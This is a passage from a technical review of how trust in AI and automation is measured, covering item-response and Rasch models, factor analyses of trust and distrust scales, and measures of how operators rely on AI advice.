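Researchers disagree about what to do when items discriminate unequally. Some prefer Rasch models, which require equal discrimination, and delete items that fail this requirement. This leaves a total score that anyone can add up by hand and interpret. Others prefer the graded response model, which lets discrimination vary. It keeps more of the original items but requires software to score each operator. Deleting items is riskier for a trust scale than for an arithmetic test, since an item about the developers' motives might fit badly because it covers something the other items leave out.

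### Precision depends on the level of trust

Cronbach's alpha gives one figure for a whole questionnaire, but a questionnaire can measure some operators well and others badly. Item-response models calculate precision at each level of trust. For a graded item,

I(θ) = sum over all answers of (slope of Pₖ)² / Pₖ

where the slope is how fast the probability of answer k changes as θ rises. An item is informative where a small change in trust would noticeably change the answer. If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of an operator's estimated trust is about 1 divided by the square root of the total.

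Twelve items like the one in the table would together provide information of 8.2 at a trust level of 0.5, for a standard error of 0.35. At a trust level of 2.5, the error would be 0.65. Operators at that level would on average choose 5 on about 11 of the 12 items, so the questionnaire does little to distinguish confident operators from uncritical ones. This is a serious weakness for studies of over-reliance, and it may be common, since answers to Jian and colleagues' scale tend to be positive. Adding more items of the same kind reduces the error only slowly. It is better to add statements that only a very trusting operator would accept, such as "I would not need to check this AI's answer even if a life depended on it".

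### Checking the model against the answers

Estimated thresholds mean little until researchers have checked whether the model fits the answers. One check, for the partial credit and rating scale models, is whether the thresholds are in the expected order. If an item offers "disagree", "neither" and "agree", and its estimated thresholds are 0.5 and −0.5, an operator whose trust level is 0 gives these answers with probabilities of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.38. "Neither" is not the most likely answer at any level of trust. Andrich takes such disorder as evidence that the answers do not represent increasing amounts of the trait. Items about an AI's sincerity could well show it, since respondents in Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' study chose the middle answer more often on items that many considered inapplicable. But thresholds can also be disordered just because few people choose a narrow middle category,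 so disorder is a reason to re-examine an item and doesn't explain what went wrong.

The graded response model cannot reveal this problem. Its thresholds are always in order, because the probability of answering 3 or higher can never be smaller than the probability of answering 4 or higher. Ordered thresholds from this model are therefore no evidence that operators used the answers as intended.

Item fit measures how far actual answers depart from the predicted ones. The operator with a trust level of 0.5 has an expected rating of 3.88 on the example item, with a standard deviation of about 1.01, so a rating of 1 would be 2.8 standard deviations below the expected rating. One such answer could be a slip, but if many operators give surprising answers to the same item, the item probably reflects something besides trust. Rasch software summarises each item's discrepancies as a fit residual,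 and researchers often reject items whose residual is outside the range from −2.5 to 2.5. A large positive residual usually means that answers to the item are too erratic, while a large negative one means that they are too predictable, often because the item nearly repeats another.

Repetition also violates local independence, the assumption that operators with the same level of trust answer each item independently of the others. Researchers need this assumption to multiply the probabilities of separate answers and to add up the items' information. If a questionnaire contained the example item twice in slightly different words, the model would count the information twice and reduce the standard error from 1.21 to 0.86, although the second answer added nothing. McGrath and colleagues' three-item scale, whose items correlate at about 0.92 on average, could be vulnerable to this. To detect dependence,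 researchers subtract the model's predictions from the answers and look for pairs of items whose residuals are still correlated.

An item can also work differently for two groups with the same level of trust, which is called differential item functioning. Pilots might judge "The system is dependable" by the standards of certified aircraft equipment, which could make all of that item's thresholds, for example, 0.5 higher for them than for office workers. At a trust level of 0.5, the expected rating would then be 3.45 for pilots and 3.88 for office workers. A researcher comparing average ratings would wrongly conclude that pilots trust the system less. If only a few items behave this way, researchers can delete them or estimate separate thresholds for each group. If all the items shift by the same amount, researchers cannot distinguish the shift from a real difference in trust using the answers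 alone.

### How many respondents the models need

Models with more parameters need more responses to estimate them. For a 12-item scale with seven answer options per item, such as Jian and colleagues', the rating scale model has 17 item parameters, the partial credit model 72 and the graded response model 84. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) describes a restricted graded response model in which each item has its own difficulty but all items share one set of thresholds. If each item also has its own discrimination, this version has 29 parameters.

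A common rule of thumb for Rasch analysis is that about 500 respondents give stable results. McGrath and colleagues' four studies each had 180 to 270 participants, and experiments with professional operators are usually far smaller. The number of people who choose each answer matters more than the total. If 2% of 270 respondents choose the lowest rating, about five people determine where its threshold lies. Researchers with small samples can use thresholds from an earlier, larger study if the items work the same way in both.

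### Several operators rating several systems

All the models so far describe one system at a time. When several operators rate several AI systems, a high rating may come from a trusted system or from an operator who trusts everything. Linacre's many-facet Rasch model separates the two by adding a term for each. In a version for trust,

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = gₙ + sⱼ − bᵢ − τₖ

where gₙ is operator n's general readiness to give high trust ratings, sⱼ is how much operators trust system j, and bᵢ and τₖ are the difficulties of the item and the step, as in Andrich's model. For example, with gₙ = 0.5, sⱼ = 0.5, bᵢ = 0.2 and τₖ = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.5. The higher of the two neighbouring answers is then about 1.65 times as likely as the lower.

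Such a model is useful when not every operator can try every system. Suppose an easily pleased analyst rates only system A and a sceptical one rates only system B. System A will get higher ratings even if people who know both systems trust them equally. No calculation could determine from these ratings alone whether the difference comes from the analysts or the systems. The model can correct for differences between operators, but only if enough of them rate more than one system to link all the systems.

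The model also assumes that operators differ only in how high or low they rate the systems overall. This assumption often fails for trust, because an analyst who saw system A miss an important alert may trust it less than system B, while her colleagues trust A more. Researchers can add a term for each pair of operator and system, but they then need more ratings for each pair.

### A Rasch analysis of attitudes to AI

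The Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory is an example of these methods applied to a related subject, attitudes to AI in general. These attitudes differ from trust because a person can welcome AI as a technology and still distrust the system they are using. Only one of the inventory's 16 items mentions trust: "I trust AI to make fair and transparent decisions that affect me or others."

Krägeloh and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, adapted 44 candidate items from two questionnaires about robots and wrote another 52 with the help of AI tools. In January 2024, 604 adults in the United States rated all 96 items on a five-point scale from "not agree at all" to "completely agree". A statistical test supported the partial credit model, so the researchers let each item have its own thresholds. This is a reason for some caution about the rating scale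 model, because the steps between answers differed across items even though the labels were the same.

Krägeloh and colleagues first reverse-scored the 54 negative items and analysed all 96 items as one scale, deleting the worst-fitting items in rounds. As they deleted negative items, the remaining negative items fitted the scale increasingly poorly. After 82 deletions, the 14 items left were all positive. The researchers judged that this scale no longer represented attitudes to AI, and they started again by analysing the positive and negative items separately.

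Some of the 42 positive items fitted badly, with residuals of up to 14.63 against a limit of 2.5. The researchers removed the worst items first, then tightened the limit in stages until ten items remained and none exceeded it. The ten items as a set still did not fit. The researchers then removed an item that people aged 18 to 35 endorsed more strongly than people aged 58 to 89 with the same overall attitude (differential item functioning). They dropped another because it read as a statement of fact about AI rather than an attitude.

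The remaining eight items still failed the overall test. Four of them began with "I believe", and the researchers suspected that the shared wording made the answers more alike. When they combined those four into one larger item, the model fitted (p = 0.24, where values below 0.05 would count as misfit). The researchers cut the negative items from 54 to eight, partly by removing two statements so obvious that almost nobody could disagree. Again, the model fitted only after they combined some items, in this case six that began with "I am" (p = 0.28). The inventory therefore has two separate eight-item scores.

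The final scales are short and still fairly precise. The person separation index, the Rasch counterpart of alpha, was 0.87 for the positive items and 0.85 for the negative ones, down from 0.96 and 0.97 for the full sets. But the same 604 people's answers were used to choose which items to delete and to test the result, so some items may have survived because they happened to fit this sample. The good fit also depends on combining items after the uncombined set had failed, so it needs confirming with new respondents.

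*Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports a design that avoids this problem. The researchers chose ten items using three existing UK samples of about 300 people each, based on a Rasch analysis, factor analysis and their own judgement of the wording. They then tested the ten items on a new sample of 500, where they performed well again. In *Rasch Variable Mapping*, Ferster describes a Rasch calibration of another scale of attitudes to AI, for use in education.

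### Item-response studies of trust are scarce

Item-response analyses of questionnaires about trust in AI or automation are hard to find, and there may be almost none. Item-response models do work for other kinds of trust. *Measuring trust in public health authorities in the United States* applied the graded response model to eight items on whether the authorities mean well, and used item information to identify weak items. *A Spanish-Language Patient-Reported Outcome Measure for Trust in Pregnancy Care Clinician* used item-response theory to choose the best subset of its candidate items. In *Comparison of Trust Assessment Scales Based on Item Response Theory*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared three interpersonal trust scales using data from 725 Chinese students. *A Bifactor Model of Trait Trust, Distrust, and Suspicion* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2022) may be the closest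 to human factors research, but it studied lasting traits rather than trust in a particular system.

Researchers who study trust in automation usually select items with simpler statistics. In *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale*, which translates Jian and colleagues' scale, 310 people answered the 12 items. For each item, the researchers compared respondents in the top and bottom 27% of total scores and checked that the item correlated with the total at 0.30 or more. Every item passed both checks. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) used the same kind of comparison for trust before and after a task. These checks catch items unrelated to the rest, but they are easy to pass, partly because each item contributes to the total that defines the high and low groups. They also don't locate the thresholds or show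 which operators a scale measures poorly.

Researchers have mostly used factor analysis to find out how many latent variables a questionnaire reflects. Wright used it for this purpose in a US Army Research Laboratory report on Jian and colleagues' scale, and Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) applied it to two automation trust scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. Factor analysis can also help to shorten a scale. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, found two factors and removed two redundant items, leaving six.

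The gap between the two traditions is smaller than it looks, because factor analysis designed for ordered answers is nearly the same model as Samejima's. It assumes that behind each rating lies a continuous response, equal to λθ plus random error, where the loading λ (lambda) is the correlation between that response and the latent variable. An operator gives a higher rating each time the hidden response passes a cut-off. If θ and the hidden response both have a standard deviation of 1, the loadings and cut-offs c convert into the parameters of the graded response model:

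a ≈ 1.7 × λ / √(1 − λ²)

bₖ = cₖ / λ

The factor of 1.7 converts between the logistic curve in the formula above and the normal curve used in factor analysis, which have almost the same shape once rescaled. The example item, with a discrimination of 1.5, has a loading of about 0.66 and cut-offs at about −1.32, −0.66, 0 and 0.66.

Researchers who have already run this kind of ordinal factor analysis therefore have nearly everything they need to calculate item information and see where their scale is imprecise. Many factor analyses instead treat the ratings as continuous and estimate no cut-offs, so researchers can recover only the discriminations, and only roughly. The loadings for the Chinese version of Jian and colleagues' scale ran from 0.56 to 0.82, which would correspond to discriminations between about 1.1 and 2.4. If those figures are even approximately right, the item with the highest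 discrimination provides considerably more information about an operator's trust than the item with the lowest, but the usual average weights them equally.

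## Whether trust is one quantity or several

Researchers often reduce a trust questionnaire to one number per operator, as McGrath and colleagues did when they averaged all 12 items of Jian and colleagues' scale. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Operators who give a high answer to one trust item tend to give high answers to the others.
2. The answers go together because they all depend on one latent variable, the operator's trust.
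3. One score per operator is therefore enough.

An analyst who trusts the alert AI's competence but not its maker's aims is a hard case for this argument. She has watched it label alerts correctly for months, but she suspects that the company tuned it to play down faults in its own products. Suppose her ratings average 6 on the seven trust statements in Jian and colleagues' scale and 5 on the five distrust statements. With the distrust ratings reversed, her score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 12, or 4.75. A colleague with milder views, whose ratings average 5 and 3.6, also scores 4.75. But only the analyst has a reason to check every alert about the maker's products.

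Critics of the single score make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, so a person can have a lot of both. Another is that trust has several grounds, such as competence and good intentions, which do not always occur together. The last is that the structure of trust differs between people or changes within one person over time.

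### How closely the answers go together

Answers to trust items usually correlate. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a four-item scale by Lee and Moray in which ratings of predictability and dependability mirrored the rating of trust. Many researchers who adopted the scale kept only the trust item.

The strength of the correlation between trust and distrust depends partly on which systems people rate. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 US adults two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work well and the other work badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one made errors such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in Jian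 and colleagues' scale after each video. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. Average distrust was 2.31 for the good chatbot and 4.81 for the bad one.

Across all 2,970 questionnaires, trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between good and bad systems, which affected both scores. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. The weaker correlation is more relevant to an employer who wants to know which of its analysts trust an AI too much, because the analysts are all rating the same system.

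### Trust and distrust as two factors

Items can correlate even when no single latent variable explains the correlations. If one does, the correlation between any two items should equal the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72. Confirmatory factor analysis compares the correlations a proposed model implies with those in the data.

Researchers usually report three measures of fit. SRMR is roughly the average gap between the correlations implied by the model and the actual correlations. RMSEA also measures misfit, but adjusts for the number of parameters in the model. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The table gives the results for Jian and colleagues' scale in the video study.

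| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for good fit | below 0.06 | 0.08 or less | 0.95 or more |
| One factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Two factors (trust and distrust) | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model fails on all three measures. Adding a second factor raises the loadings of the distrust items from 0.48–0.75 to 0.68–0.82 and hardly changes those of the trust items. The single factor was thus mostly a trust factor that described the distrust items poorly. But the two-factor model also misses the standard for RMSEA by a wide margin, so it probably leaves out some structure too. Scharowski and colleagues advise averaging the trust and distrust items separately rather than calculating a total.

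Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the two correlated at about −0.95 in the word ratings behind their scale. The correlation shows that words that suggest trust do not suggest distrust, but an operator can still hold both attitudes toward the same machine.

In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) studied people who had worked with automation. They pooled six US Army Research Laboratory experiments in which participants searched for targets with an autonomous agent and supervised a vehicle. Participants filled in the scale after each trial, producing 503 usable questionnaires from 91 people. The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis, which does not require specifying beforehand which items belong together. The distrust items loaded on one factor at 0.71 to 0.87, and the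 trust items on another at 0.62 to 0.93. With the distrust items reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when the analysis used only each person's first questionnaire.

Wright and colleagues used eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the items' variance it accounts for, and a value of 1 equals one item's worth. The first three eigenvalues were 7.20, 1.98 and 0.56, and they kept every factor above 1, which left two. This rule is lenient, since even random answers from 91 people to 12 items would produce several eigenvalues above 1. The sharp drop after the second factor is better evidence for two factors. Wright and colleagues also wrote that the two-factor model fitted well, but their tests found statistically significant misfit, and they did not report how well a one-factor model would have fitted.

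The researchers discarded questionnaires as contradictory if at least three distrust ratings were the same as at least four trust ratings. Someone who both strongly trusts and strongly distrusts the agent could answer this way, so discarding these questionnaires should make trust and distrust look more like opposites. Two factors still appeared, which makes the result more convincing.

Other studies had similar results. Wright and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment with 60 students in which a model with two related factors also fitted best. In *Understanding Trust in Automation*, Biermann, Otten and Ziefle found distinct dimensions of trust and distrust in research on mobility and medicine.

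Trust and distrust can also be separated on theoretical grounds. Scharowski and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that trust is calm and lets people take risks, while distrust is more emotional and prompts them to protect themselves. In an earlier version of their paper (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), they add that trust and distrust activate different areas of the brain. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because different nerve endings respond to warmth and to cold even though temperature is a single quantity.

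Scharowski and colleagues also give an example of a person with high trust and high distrust, who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it to supply scientific references. These attitudes concern different tasks, and the person may have only one level of trust for each, just as an operator could trust the alert AI on routine alerts and distrust it on unusual ones. A better example would be someone who both trusts and distrusts the chatbot to write poems.

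### Whether the distrust factor comes from the wording

The distrust statements in Jian and colleagues' scale are also the negatively worded ones, so the second factor may reflect how people respond to negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this objection and note that questionnaires about usability and the look of websites have split in the same way, which researchers treated as an artefact. They reply that trust and distrust, unlike positive and negative opinions of a website, have a theoretical basis. That is a reason to look for two factors, but it doesn't rule out wording as the cause of the two they found.

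To see how wording could do so, suppose that trust is a single variable with a variance of 1, and that people also differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind. Call the variance of this habit v. The habit raises the trust ratings. It also raises the distrust ratings, which become lower once the researcher reverses them. Apart from random error, trust items then measure trust plus the habit, and reversed distrust items measure trust minus the habit. The correlation between the two factors is

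(1 − v) / (1 + v)

If v is 0.2, the correlation is 0.67, close to the 0.69 in Wright and colleagues' first questionnaires. A single kind of trust and a modest habit of agreeing could produce two factors much like theirs. They removed contradictory answers, which should have weakened any such habit but would not have eliminated it.

Scharowski and colleagues' other main evidence could also be explained by some participants ticking high numbers on every scale. Positive feelings while watching the videos correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust but only −0.32 with trust. If distrust were just low trust, each pair of correlations should be about the same size with opposite signs. But participants who tick high numbers on every scale raise all four correlations. Raising correlations of 0.29 and −0.29 by 0.12 would give the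 reported pair for positive feelings, and raising correlations of 0.39 and −0.39 by 0.07 would give the pair for negative feelings.

Trust and distrust mirror each other more closely in the scale for AI health advice. Kopka and colleagues found that the two scores correlated at −0.79. Trust correlated at 0.67 with Jian and colleagues' scale and at 0.53 with general propensity to trust, while distrust correlated at −0.66 and −0.46 with the same measures. For this kind of advice, the distrust score seems to add little information to the trust score.

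Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying wording and content independently. "I have little confidence in the system" is negatively worded but expresses low trust without suspicion. "The system is open about what it does" is positively worded but denies deception. If distrust is a separate attitude, the openness statement should group with the statements about deception, and the confidence statement with the trust items. If wording is the cause, each should group with the statements worded in the same direction. Researchers could also give the same people positive and negative statements on an unrelated subject, such as their office furniture, and check whether the supposed distrust factor predicts a tendency to agree with both.

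Another test is whether trust and distrust have different causes or effects. In the video study, the quality of the system accounted for 45% of the variance in trust and 41% of the variance in distrust, so it affected both about equally. In one of the experiments that Wright and colleagues reanalysed, on all four trials trust was related to how reliable participants thought the agent was, while distrust was clearly related to it on only one. They take this as evidence that the two are distinct. But the experiment had only 20 participants, and distrust would also show weaker relationships if its score partly measured response habits. The evidence would be stronger if distrust predicted some outcome better than trust did, such as how often operators check the AI's answers.

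Jian and colleagues' scale clearly produces two factors, but it is still uncertain how much of the second one is distrust.

### Different grounds for trust

Even if distrust is only low trust, a single score still has trouble representing the analyst who doubts the maker's aims, because her doubts concern only one ground of trust. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance, on the process behind it and on its designers' purpose. Yamani and colleagues tested whether operators make the same distinction. They combined data from four flight-simulator experiments in which 129 students kept a moving target on course while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor other instruments. The students filled in Jian and colleagues' scale and one by Chancey and colleagues, which has separate items for performance, process and purpose.

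Performance, process and purpose formed three distinct factors in one questionnaire, and trust and distrust again formed two in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire. The overall factors of the two questionnaires were only weakly related. Jian and colleagues' trust factor predicted performance, process and purpose, with small to medium effects, but their distrust factor predicted none of the three. The choice of questionnaire can therefore change a study's conclusion. In one of the experiments, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust than those who did two, but only on Jian and colleagues' questionnaire.

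In another of the experiments, making the tracking task harder lowered ratings of performance and process but not of purpose. A single trust score would hide this difference. Overloaded operators may see less of what an alarm does and how it works, but they have no new reason to doubt its purpose.

These results need confirming with more people. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 observations per estimated parameter, and a two-factor model of Jian and colleagues' scale alone has 25 parameters. The purpose items may also miss the analyst's concern. Chancey and colleagues adapted them from an older scale of faith in computers, and an operator can have faith that a system will handle an unfamiliar case but still distrust its maker.

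*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) divides trust into cognitive trust, about competence and reliability, and affective trust, about care and warmth. It uses a semantic differential, in which people place a system between two opposite words, such as "unreliable" and "reliable" or "apathetic" and "empathetic". This format avoids the problem of negative statements, but it can't test whether distrust is separate from trust, because nobody can mark a system as both reliable and unreliable.

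In their survey, 151 people each read two stories about a human or AI assistant and rated it on 33 word pairs. The ratings formed two factors, which had a correlation of 0.78 and so shared about 61% of their variance. The researchers removed six pairs that did not clearly belong to either factor, which left 18 cognitive and nine affective pairs and made the factors look cleaner. But the removed pairs included "malicious–benevolent" and "insincere–sincere", which the analyst would have needed to express her doubts.

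The follow-up analysis supports two factors less strongly than it appears to. Shang and colleagues describe it as a comparison with a one-factor model, but the reported degrees of freedom match a model in which all 33 items are unrelated. Almost any model would fit better than that one, and because the two factors correlate at 0.78, a single factor might have fit nearly as well as two. The fit figures also imply about 300 responses, as in the original survey, so the test may not have used new data.

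In one of their experiments, 44 people read conversations with a warm chatbot and a cold one. On a seven-point scale, the warm chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust and 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust, so warmth raised ratings of competence almost as much as ratings of warmth. In another experiment, with 168 people, the researchers added the moral items from Ullman and Malle's questionnaire, and words such as "ethical" and "principled" formed a third factor. Moral trust did not help to predict overall trust, but the chatbots were advising on Wi-Fi problems and personal conflicts, and nothing in the conversations gave readers reason to doubt the chatbots' morals.

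### A scale with one factor

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, covered even more varied grounds for trust and found only one factor. They asked 752 people in the UK to rate eight statements about the language model they used most, each from 0 to 10. Every statement began "I trust my primary LLM will" and ended with a different quality, such as giving accurate information, keeping personal data secure or complying with the law.

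The researchers chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which is stricter than keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. In this method, software repeatedly generates random data for the same number of people and items and calculates the eigenvalues. The researchers kept a factor only if its eigenvalue was above the 95th percentile of the corresponding random values. They counted only variance that the items share, so all the eigenvalues are low. In half of the sample, the first eigenvalue was 4.75, against an average of 0.60 for random data. The second was 0.21, which was above the random average of 0.14 but below the 95th percentile, so they kept one factor.

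In the other half of the sample, the eight loadings ranged from 0.65 to 0.76, and the one-factor model had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09. To reach this fit, the researchers had to let some pairs of items (apparently three, judging by the degrees of freedom) correlate for reasons other than the common factor. They attributed the high RMSEA to chance, but chance does not fully explain it, because 95% of RMSEA values in their own simulations of a correct model fell between about 0.05 and 0.08.

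The format of the questionnaire also favoured one factor. All eight statements were positive, so a distrust factor could not appear. They also opened with the same words, and results from the AI Attitudes Inventory show that a shared opening can make answers more alike. Yankouskaya and colleagues surveyed only people who used a model almost daily or relied on it heavily, so someone who had stopped using a model because of its maker would not have taken part.

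People may trust an AI more in some respects than in others even when their ratings fit a single factor perfectly. The average rating was 7.9 for performing well across topics but 5.9 for keeping data secure. Factor analysis uses correlations, which are unaffected by such differences in averages. If everyone rated data security exactly two points below competence, the two items would correlate perfectly and form one factor, although every user trusted the model less with their data. The total score alone would not show a designer which aspect needed improvement.

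### Competence without good intentions

*The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the analyst's situation. In the study, 923 Swiss adults rated eight statements about AI. Six statements, mostly about competence, formed one factor, with loadings from 0.47 to 0.75. The other two, "AI can intentionally do bad things" and "AI can intentionally give wrong advice", formed a second, with loadings of 0.89 and 0.92. No statement had a loading larger than 0.15, positive or negative, on the other factor, so views of AI's competence were barely related to views of its intentions.

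Participants also chose how much AI or humans should be involved in 17 tasks, from weather forecasts to court judgments. People who scored higher on the competence factor wanted more AI involvement, but scores on the intentions factor made no significant difference. On this evidence, an operator like the analyst might be as willing to use the AI as someone without her doubts. Her suspicion might matter only for particular outputs, and a general survey could not detect that.

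The second factor is hard to interpret because it has only two statements, which are nearly the same. A person who thinks software cannot intend anything would reject both without trusting AI at all. Neither statement mentions the people behind the AI. Michel and Siegrist measured trust in providers and regulators with three other questions, and people who trusted them more also had higher competence scores and less fear of bad intentions. The analyst's doubts about the maker would therefore probably affect her view of the AI, but Michel and Siegrist did not test all these questions in one factor analysis.

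### Between people and within one person

When each person completes a questionnaire only once, factor analysis describes differences between people but can't show whether the same person's ratings change together. Suppose three analysts rate both the AI's competence and its maker's aims at 3, 5 and 7 respectively. After a week of missed alerts, each lowers the competence rating by two points and leaves the other unchanged. The two ratings correlate perfectly across the analysts both before and after that week, so a factor analysis at either time would suggest a single factor, even though only one of the ratings changed.

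Multilevel factor analysis separates these two sources of variation. It estimates one set of factors from differences between people's averages and another from how each person's answers vary around their own average. Yamani and colleagues used this method because their students had filled in the scales repeatedly. But they specified the same factors at both levels, so they did not look for a different structure within individuals.

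Wright and colleagues' data suggest that such a difference may exist. The correlation between their factors was 0.69 in people's first questionnaires and 0.56 in the full set, as would happen if trust and distrust became less closely related with experience. But 213 of the 503 questionnaires came from one experiment with 27 people, and something particular to that experiment could also explain the lower correlation.

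Trust can also vary with the situation. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* found that trust in a car in a given situation was separable from general trust in automation. But in Scharowski and colleagues' study, situational trust correlated at 0.85 with the trust items in Jian and colleagues' scale. The contrast between good and bad systems must have inflated that correlation, but people who have just watched one system probably answer both kinds of question largely from what they saw.

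The structure of trust may also differ between groups of people. Researchers check this by testing for measurement invariance, which means that the groups share the same factors and loadings, and that people with equal trust give the same answers on average whichever group they belong to. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that their scale worked the same way for men and women. Comparing beginners with experienced operators would be more informative, because a beginner may answer every item from one general impression, while an analyst who has used the AI for a year has had the chance to form separate views of its accuracy, its workings and its maker.

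### When a total score is good enough

A questionnaire can measure several things and still produce a useful total if those things have enough in common. Bifactor models estimate how much they have in common. In these models, each answer depends on a general factor that affects every item, one group factor that affects only items of the same kind, and random error. For Jian and colleagues' scale, the general factor would be overall trust, and the two group factors would be whatever else the trust items share and whatever else the distrust items share.

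The share of the variation in total scores that comes from the general factor is called omega-hierarchical:

ωₕ = (sum of the items' general loadings)² / variance of the total score

In the earlier example of a scale with seven trust and five distrust items, items of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and items of different kinds at 0.3. Only the general factor connects items of different kinds, so if all general loadings are equal, each is √0.3, or 0.55. The square of their sum, 43.2, is the general factor's share of the total score's variance of 76.4. Omega-hierarchical is therefore 0.57, although alpha is 0.92. More than 40% of the variation in scores comes from something other than overall trust. Razin and Feigh cite minimum values for omega-hierarchical of 0.65 to 0.70, depending on how strongly the items divide into groups.

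A rough version of the same calculation for Scharowski and colleagues' results gives an omega-hierarchical of about 0.82 across all the videos, assuming trust and distrust depend equally on the general factor. This would justify using a total score to compare good systems with bad ones. Among people who watched the same video, omega-hierarchical falls to about 0.63 if random error is the same throughout. A total score is therefore much less suitable for ranking operators who use the same AI.

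A total also makes sense when the factor being studied is expected to move all the parts in the same direction. Wright and colleagues compared both scoring methods in the experiment with 20 participants. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in missing parts of the agent's reasoning than when the agent did so itself (p < 0.01). With separate scores, the fall in trust was only marginally significant (p < 0.06), and distrust did not change significantly. They recommend separate scores, but in this comparison the total detected the difference more clearly, probably because the small changes in trust and distrust added up.

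Some researchers might instead defend a total score by treating trust as the sum of its parts rather than their common cause. Razin and Feigh call this a formative construct. An index of living standards works this way, since income and housing count towards it whether or not they correlate. Researchers then need to justify the weight they give each part. Averaging Jian and colleagues' items gives trust seven-twelfths of the weight and distrust five-twelfths, and averaging Shang and colleagues' word pairs gives cognitive trust twice the weight of affective trust. In both cases, the weights depend only on how many items were retained for each part.

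Whatever the weights, a total score would let the analyst's confidence in the AI's accuracy offset her suspicion of the maker's aims. Separate trust and distrust scores would show that her views are mixed, but an operator who thinks the AI makes dangerous mistakes could also score high on distrust. A researcher who needs to distinguish these cases has to use separate questions about competence and the maker's intentions, as in Körber's questionnaire, and report both scores.

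## Measuring reliance, and whether trust ratings predict it

Trust questionnaires record what operators say about an AI, but an employer usually needs to know how operators use its answers. This is hard to measure because an operator who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed it or may have reached the same conclusion independently.

To separate the two, suppose the operator in the alert example judges each of the 200 alerts, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. The operator's first answer matches the AI's on 140 alerts, of which both get 120 right and 20 wrong. On the other 60, the AI is right on 40, and the operator switches to its answer on 30 of those. The operator is right on the remaining 20 but keeps the original answer on only 8. If the operator never changes an answer that the AI shares, 158 final answers are right, or 79%, compared with 80% for the AI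 alone.

### What each measure counts

Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 182 out of 200, or 91%, which suggests an operator who accepts almost everything. But 140 of those matches would have occurred even without the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason some researchers prefer the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The operator does so on 42 of the 60 alerts where they initially disagreed, or 70%. The switch fraction leaves out any influence the AI has when it agrees with the operator, such as persuading an unsure operator to stop investigating.

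A face-classification experiment shows how agreement can mislead. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to classify 80 faces as real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction attributed to either an AI or other people, and half the predictions were right. On average, participants matched 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues concluded that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

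The gap would appear even if nobody had read the guidance, so it doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers' baseline accuracy for people without guidance was 67%. A person with that accuracy who ignored every prediction would still match about 26.8 of the right predictions and 13.2 of the wrong ones. By this estimate, the guidance added 3.5 matches when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong, so good and bad advice swayed people about equally. People with guidance had an overall accuracy of 66%, no better than the baseline.

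When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an operator first puts the chance of a real problem at 40%, the AI says 80% and the operator settles on 70%, the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the operator ignored the advice and 1 that they adopted it. The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate. Averages can also mislead, since an operator who adopts half the estimates outright and ignores the rest has the same average, 0.5, as one who always meets the AI halfway. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down.)

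For alarms, human factors researchers often distinguish "compliance", which is acting on an alarm, from "reliance", which is carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. False alarms give operators a reason to comply less, and missed faults give them a reason to rely less. Suppose an AI labels 100 alerts as real problems and 100 as harmless. One operator accepts 95 of the warnings and 75 of the all-clears, while another accepts 75 of the warnings and 95 of the all-clears. Both agree with the AI 85% of the time, but the second is more likely to miss a problem that the AI has labelled harmless.

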